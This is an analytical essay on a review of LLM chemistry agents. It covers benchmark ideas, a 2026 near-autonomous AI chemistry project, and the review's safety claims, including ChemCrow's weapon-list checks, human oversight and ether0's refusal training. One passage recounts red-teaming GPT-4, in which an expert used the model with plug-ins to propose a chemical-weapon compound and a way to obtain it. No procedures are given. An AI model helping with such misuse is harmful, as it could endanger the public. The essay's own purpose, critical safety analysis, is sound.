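As a remedy, Ramos and colleagues propose Bloom's taxonomy, an education scheme that ranks thinking skills in six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. In chemistry, recalling a boiling point would belong near the bottom and devising a new type of reaction at the top. They judge that LLMs and agents can support the lower levels but fall short of human experts at the higher ones. They do not supply the test questions or scoring rule needed to turn the taxonomy into a benchmark.

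A test based on the taxonomy would be difficult to build because a task's level depends on what the model has already seen. For GPT-4, planning a synthesis of paracetamol was probably recall rather than creation. Agents also do not master the levels in order, although the taxonomy suggests they would. ChemCrow helped to design a new chromophore, yet it sometimes misread a short SMILES string, which is a failure of understanding. A single grade for the highest level reached would hide this unevenness, so a useful test would score each level separately and use problems whose answers are not in the training data.

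### A near-autonomous chemist in 2026

The review's low assessment of agents' higher-order thinking no longer fits the evidence. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project with Molecule.one, a company whose AI system, Maria, runs an automated chemistry laboratory. The team connected Maria to GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model, and asked for improvements to one of several important classes of reaction.

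GPT-5.4 chose to work on a difficult version of Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms the carbon–nitrogen bonds common in medicines. This version joins boronic acids to primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds related to many drugs, and usually gives low yields. The model proposed adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, which surprised chemists on the project. Maria turned the proposal into detailed instructions and ran 10,080 small reactions in two rounds, and the model helped analyse the first round and plan the second. TEMPO stood out among ten oxidants, and in the second round a much cheaper related compound worked nearly as well.

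The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%, so most reactions still yielded 30% or less. Chemists then repeated the reactions for 14 pairs of starting materials by hand at a larger scale. Eleven pairs gave a higher yield with the additive, and for eight of those the yield more than doubled.

On Bloom's scale, this work includes both creation, because the model produced a new and useful idea, and analysis of the results. The system and the scientists shared the evaluation. The system generated and ranked thousands of proposals using prompts the scientists wrote, and chemists chose four of the top-ranked ones to test. They also corrected some experimental plans, most importantly by ruling out a solvent that might have reacted with the stronger oxidants, and helped prepare reagents and equipment. OpenAI therefore calls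 the process "near-autonomous" and says it does not show AI running a research programme from end to end.

The report is also stronger evidence than most of the laboratory runs in the review. It gives the number of reactions, includes the pairs that did not improve, and reports that one of the four selected proposals failed while the other three held up in Maria's laboratory. These results don't establish the model's success rate, because people picked the four proposals from a much larger set. The automatic ranking could have the same weakness as ChemCrow's automatic grader, which gave high scores to fluent but wrong chemistry, though here experiments showed which proposals worked.

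OpenAI and Molecule.one have a commercial interest in the result, and the repeat experiments were done within the project. Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint, and OpenAI took their assessments as support for its view that the finding was new. Reading a preprint is a weaker check than repeating the reactions, and OpenAI says the next test is for independent laboratories to reproduce the result.

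## What the review says about safety and dual use, and how it holds up

Ramos and colleagues devote two paragraphs to ethics and safety, about 130 words in a 59-page article. They name two concerns, biased predictions and the misuse of chemical knowledge that AI produces, and then make six claims:

- Current alignment methods, which train a model to behave as people want, may not be enough to ensure safety.
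- Human evaluation alone does not scale.
- The field lacks specialised models for risk control and reliable safety evaluations.
- Developers urgently need to automate red-teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for harmful behaviour.
- Developers should make it a priority to reduce harmful hallucinations.
- Dual-use risk, which exists because the same knowledge or tool can serve good or harmful ends, is a human responsibility. Safety assessments at publication, or indirect regulation by the scientific community, should control it.

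Ramos, Collison and White cite two papers for the first two claims and credit the same papers with a call for regulation at several levels. They offer no evidence of their own for any of the six claims. Their other remarks on safety are scattered through their descriptions of particular agents.

### Alignment as training on human preferences

Ramos, Collison and White discuss alignment at more length in their introduction to LLMs, mainly as matching a model's output to human preferences about accuracy, style, tone and ethics. After fine-tuning, developers may use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes complete answers and receives rewards that reflect people's judgements of them. Other methods train the model directly on comparisons between two answers, without rewards.

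Ramos and colleagues also use the word "align" for things that have little to do with safety. They describe aligning a model to a scientific task, and "aligning" the cheminformatics agent CACTUS by adding chemistry information to its prompt, which made its predictions more accurate. An agent they call aligned may therefore not be safe.

Preference training also has a limit that matters more for agents than for chatbots, because people rate what a model writes, but the danger of a laboratory step can depend on what the agent did earlier or on what is already in the flask. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, point out that a sequence of actions may be harmful even when each action is harmless alone. They want developers to train agents on records of how experts work, and note that such records are scarce because scientists publish their results but seldom publish a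 log of their decisions. This is a good argument for the review's first claim, and it is more specific than the review's own.

### The two papers behind the passage

One of the two papers the review cites is *Identifying the risks of LM agents with an LM-emulated sandbox* (2023), by Ruan, Dong and colleagues. (A different Ruan led the work on LLM-RDF, the team of six synthesis agents.) In this method, a language model simulates the agent's tools. The agent issues a command and gets back a plausible result, but nothing happens in the real world, so testers can watch it make a dangerous mistake without harming anyone. This partly addresses the problem of scale, since testers need not build or risk the real tools. In chemistry, however, the test will miss an accident if the model simulating the laboratory doesn't know that two substances react violently.

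The other is a position paper, *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, in which Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) classify the risks of scientific agents by the user's intent, the scientific field and the effects on the outside world. They also describe weaknesses in an agent's parts. The LLM may invent facts or be manipulated, the planner may overlook long-term risks, the agent may misuse a tool it does not understand, and its memory may lack safety knowledge. They propose three kinds of safeguard: rules for developers and users, better alignment of the agent itself, and control over its actions with feedback from its surroundings. Their main conclusion is that developers should put risk control ahead of autonomy.

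Ramos and colleagues write of the "absence" of specialised models for risk control. Such safeguards were scarce and narrow in 2024, but Tang and colleagues, the review's source for this point, name one, SciGuard, an agent built for this purpose. Its developers also made SciMT-Safety, a benchmark that scores whether a model refuses malicious requests and still helps with harmless ones. Tang and colleagues object that refusals cover only part of the problem, because an agent can also cause harm while carrying out a legitimate task.

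In the journal version, published in September 2025, Tang and colleagues are more cautious about what anyone can enforce. In the preprint, they wanted every session logged and linked to the user's licence. The journal version keeps the licence but limits monitoring to critical incidents and anonymised patterns of use, which protects laboratories' privacy but would make a malicious user harder to trace. It also adds an interim policy under which experts supervise agents closely and agents act alone only in well-understood, lower-risk work.

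Neither version of Tang and colleagues' article measures how often agents cause harm. In the journal version, they state that they neither developed nor tested exploits against existing systems. They also mention "initial validation tests" of their red-teaming criteria on chemical synthesis agents, but report no results. The article is best read as a well-organised argument about what could go wrong. It has had some influence, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of scientific agents, cites it alongside a more radical proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI" that explains but does not act. The journal version cites the Ramos review for what agents can do, so the citation does not corroborate the review's safety claims.

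### ChemCrow's safeguards

Ramos and colleagues report that ChemCrow has built-in safety checks, that its use requires oversight, and that its access to tools "has been deliberately limited" to prevent misuse. ChemCrow does have such checks. When a user asks for a synthesis, it automatically compares the molecule with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and checks a public database for an explosive-hazard classification. It stops if the molecule is on the lists and gives a warning if the molecule closely resembles a listed one. Another tool summarises the hazards to the operator and the environment. ChemCrow also asks the user's permission before launching a synthesis on the robot.

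The claim about limited tools is more doubtful. Bran and colleagues describe the toolset as limited but very easy to expand, and do not present the limit as a security measure. They argue that ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of the separate open-source tools, so "extensive mitigation strategies are not currently essential", though they would reconsider if new tools brought notable new risks. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts. If combining the tools makes chemistry easier for a beginner, it could make dangerous chemistry easier too, and ChemCrow would then be riskier than the separate tools.

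The automatic check against the lists is a strength of the design because it does not rely on the LLM to detect a danger. The hazard summary is weaker because, when the database has no information, GPT-4 is allowed to fill the gap as long as it says so. A false reassurance at that point would be the kind of harmful hallucination that the review warns about. Bran and colleagues illustrate the safeguards with one request that goes ahead and one that ChemCrow stops, but they don't give a rate of missed hazards or false alarms.

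### Human checking as a safeguard

For safety, Ramos and colleagues rely on people more than on software. They observe that the experiment-planning agents CALMS, BioPlanner, CRISPR-GPT and LLM-RDF all keep a researcher in the workflow (human-in-the-loop), and argue that this addresses dual-use concerns because people can judge whether an agent's suggestions are safe. Yet they also warn, in their safety passage, that human evaluation does not scale.

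The two statements are easier to reconcile than they seem, because they concern checks on different things. Nobody can review everything an LLM might write, but a laboratory runs a limited number of experiments, and a chemist can approve each synthesis before the robot starts. Such checks do catch errors. Chemists on the OpenAI and Molecule.one project, for example, ruled out a potentially reactive solvent. But that project ran far too many reactions to review one by one, so the chemists had to check the plans. Tang and colleagues suggest that an agent should need an expert's explicit approval for any action with too little data behind it, which is one way to decide where experts should spend their time. They concede that more thorough checks slow the work down.

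A reviewer also has to understand the proposal. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* raises the extreme case of AI systems producing science too complex for any person to verify. The problem can arise with simpler chemistry agents, because a busy or inexperienced user can approve a procedure without seeing its hazards. CRISPR-GPT, for example, is meant to help non-experts, who are least able to check its output.

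The bigger problem is that the person in the loop is usually the user. A user who wants a safe, successful experiment has good reason to look for mistakes, so the check helps prevent accidents, but it does nothing to stop a user who intends harm. Ramos and colleagues do not separate these cases, although Tang and colleagues do in the paper the review cites.

The best reply is that someone other than the user may also oversee the work. ChemCrow's syntheses ran on IBM's robotic platform, and Bran and colleagues say that human operators and expert chemists closely control work on any automated platform. An operator can refuse a user's job. Tang and colleagues would go further and require a committee of experts to approve the use of critical tools. These are serious protections, but they depend on the overseers being independent of the user, which Ramos and colleagues do not ask for. They also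 control only the use of laboratory equipment, and much of what an agent produces is written advice.

### Assessment at publication

Coscientist is one example of control at publication. Boiko and colleagues withheld the full data, code and prompts for safety reasons, pending US regulation of AI and its scientific uses. The journal's reviewers could try the system through a web application, and the team released a simpler version for other researchers to study. Ramos and colleagues note that the code was withheld and that the public example only calculates square roots of random numbers. They do not mention the brief dual-use study in the Coscientist paper's supplement, which is closer to the safety assessment they recommend.

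Withholding the code gave limited protection. Boiko and colleagues say that others can reproduce their results with agent-building frameworks that are under active development. Withholding the code also had a scientific drawback, because outsiders could not examine the exact system behind the published results.

A larger problem with assessment at publication is that it covers only what people choose to publish. A company can build an agent for its own use, or sell access to one, without submitting a paper. Developers can also add tools to a published agent after review. Still, publication makes a method available to everyone, so a check at that point can prevent more copying than a check on any single laboratory. "Indirect regulation by the scientific community" could also include regulation by funders, professional societies and universities. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*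 suggests that laboratories should decide which tasks to automate before they adopt an agent, and that journals and societies should issue guidelines. But it also describes the existing ethical and legal frameworks for research as ill-suited to AI agents, so the scientific community would have to build much of the regulation that Ramos and colleagues want to rely on.

### What the GPT-4 red team found

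White had tested GPT-4 for misuse, which the review's safety passage does not mention. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, Financial Times, 2023) reports that about 50 academics and experts each spent 10 to 40 hours over six months testing the model before its release. White told the newspaper about using GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. Plug-ins that connected the model to scientific papers and other outside information then helped with finding a way to obtain it. White expected such tools to make chemistry faster and more accurate for everyone, but also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry".

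An expert ran this demonstration on an early version of GPT-4. It showed that the model could produce a worrying proposal when given tools, but it did not show whether the compound would have worked or whether a novice could have made it. OpenAI used the red team's findings to retrain the model before release.

Others were calmer. Gaulkin's *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…* (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Lauren Kahn, a red-team member from the Council on Foreign Relations, who "didn't think it was that scary". Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, commenting on OpenAI's report, noted that the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps between acquiring materials and using a weapon. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher, doubted that research was an attacker's biggest obstacle but worried that GPT-4 could shorten that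 research.

These views conflict with White's less than they seem to. Kahn spent about 10 hours testing disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data, not chemistry. Kahn also told Murgia that the model's instructions on cyberattacks were surprisingly detailed. More importantly, Kahn was judging GPT-4 "as it stands by itself", and said the question would need another look if someone connected the model to other systems. White's warning and the review are both about connected systems, so White's experience is more directly relevant to the review than Kahn's reassurance is.

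OpenAI's own account, the GPT-4 system card, falls between the two. Gaulkin reports that OpenAI's testers concluded the model could find public but obscure information, save time and explain the results to a non-expert. They also recognised that a person needs more than information to make a weapon. OpenAI said it had reduced harmful responses in the released version, but that many risks remained.

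White later traced the start of the work on agents to red-teaming GPT-4 around October 2022. In Asimov Press' *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, White recalls seeing that models became much more accurate when paired with outside tools. This observation led to ChemCrow. It also prompted White's warning, which makes it more surprising that the review's safety passage is so short.

### The missing threat model

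The red-team accounts also reveal two gaps in the review. It has no threat model, which would specify who might cause harm, what skills and resources they have, and which step an agent would make easier. It also reports no measurement of misuse risk, such as a comparison of what people can achieve with an agent and with an ordinary search engine. Gaulkin notes that nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods either, so in 2023 even the specialists were relying on impressions.

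Without a threat model, it is hard to tell which of the review's remedies matter most. If the main danger is an accident, better hazard data and a careful user would help a lot. If it is a novice with harmful aims, refusals and independent control of laboratories matter more. A skilled group with its own equipment may gain little from an agent, and safeguards on a public agent would do little to stop that group.

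The call to automate red-teaming has the same problem, since an automated tester needs guidance on what to look for. It also needs enough chemistry to recognise a dangerous answer, and ChemCrow's automatic grader gave high marks to a synthesis that did not work. Tang and colleagues argue that red-teamers for scientific agents need expertise in both security and the scientific field. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* offers a sensible division of labour, in which outside experts probe a model and their findings become evaluations that developers can reuse. Automation can then repeat and extend the tests while experts look for new dangers.

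### Changes since the review

Developers have since begun to treat chemical misuse as a risk in the products they release. In 2025 OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use tools to carry out tasks, as High capability in biology and chemistry under its own risk framework. Assessment by journals would not have covered a commercial product at its release. But because the rating combines the two sciences, it is unclear how much of the concern was about chemistry.

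The difference matters because the two kinds of threat spread differently. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, the post's author agrees that a pathogen can multiply through a population, whereas the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone makes and releases. A threat model for chemistry should therefore emphasize production, which is also where an agent connected to a laboratory differs most from a chatbot.

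Safety evaluations need to cover the connections between models, because testing each model separately could miss a risk that appears only when one model's output feeds into another, as routinely happens in an agent like ChemCrow. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *NIST AISI RFI* (2024), a response to the US AI Safety Institute from the same month as the review, asks for methods that can test two or more chemical or biological models chained together. This request is more precise than the review's call for reliable safety evaluations.

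White and Ramos have also gone further on safety in practice than they did in the review. They co-wrote *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), which presents ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. In *ether0*, FutureHouse says that it monitors and filters the agents on its own platform. It could not rely on that for ether0, because anyone can download the model's weights, so it trained the model to refuse to design internationally controlled compounds and red-teamed it before release. FutureHouse reports that the model generally refuses, and that the model offers little or no help with the practical know-how of setting up reactions and purifying products.

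That last remark is a first step towards a threat model, since it separates designing a molecule from making one. But it applies only to ether0, and an agent could combine such a model with others that plan syntheses. FutureHouse was also testing its own product, and White now has a commercial stake in the field as co-founder and chief technology officer of Edison Scientific, which grew out of FutureHouse. Even so, training a model to refuse and monitoring its use are controls on deployment, which the review's two paragraphs omit.
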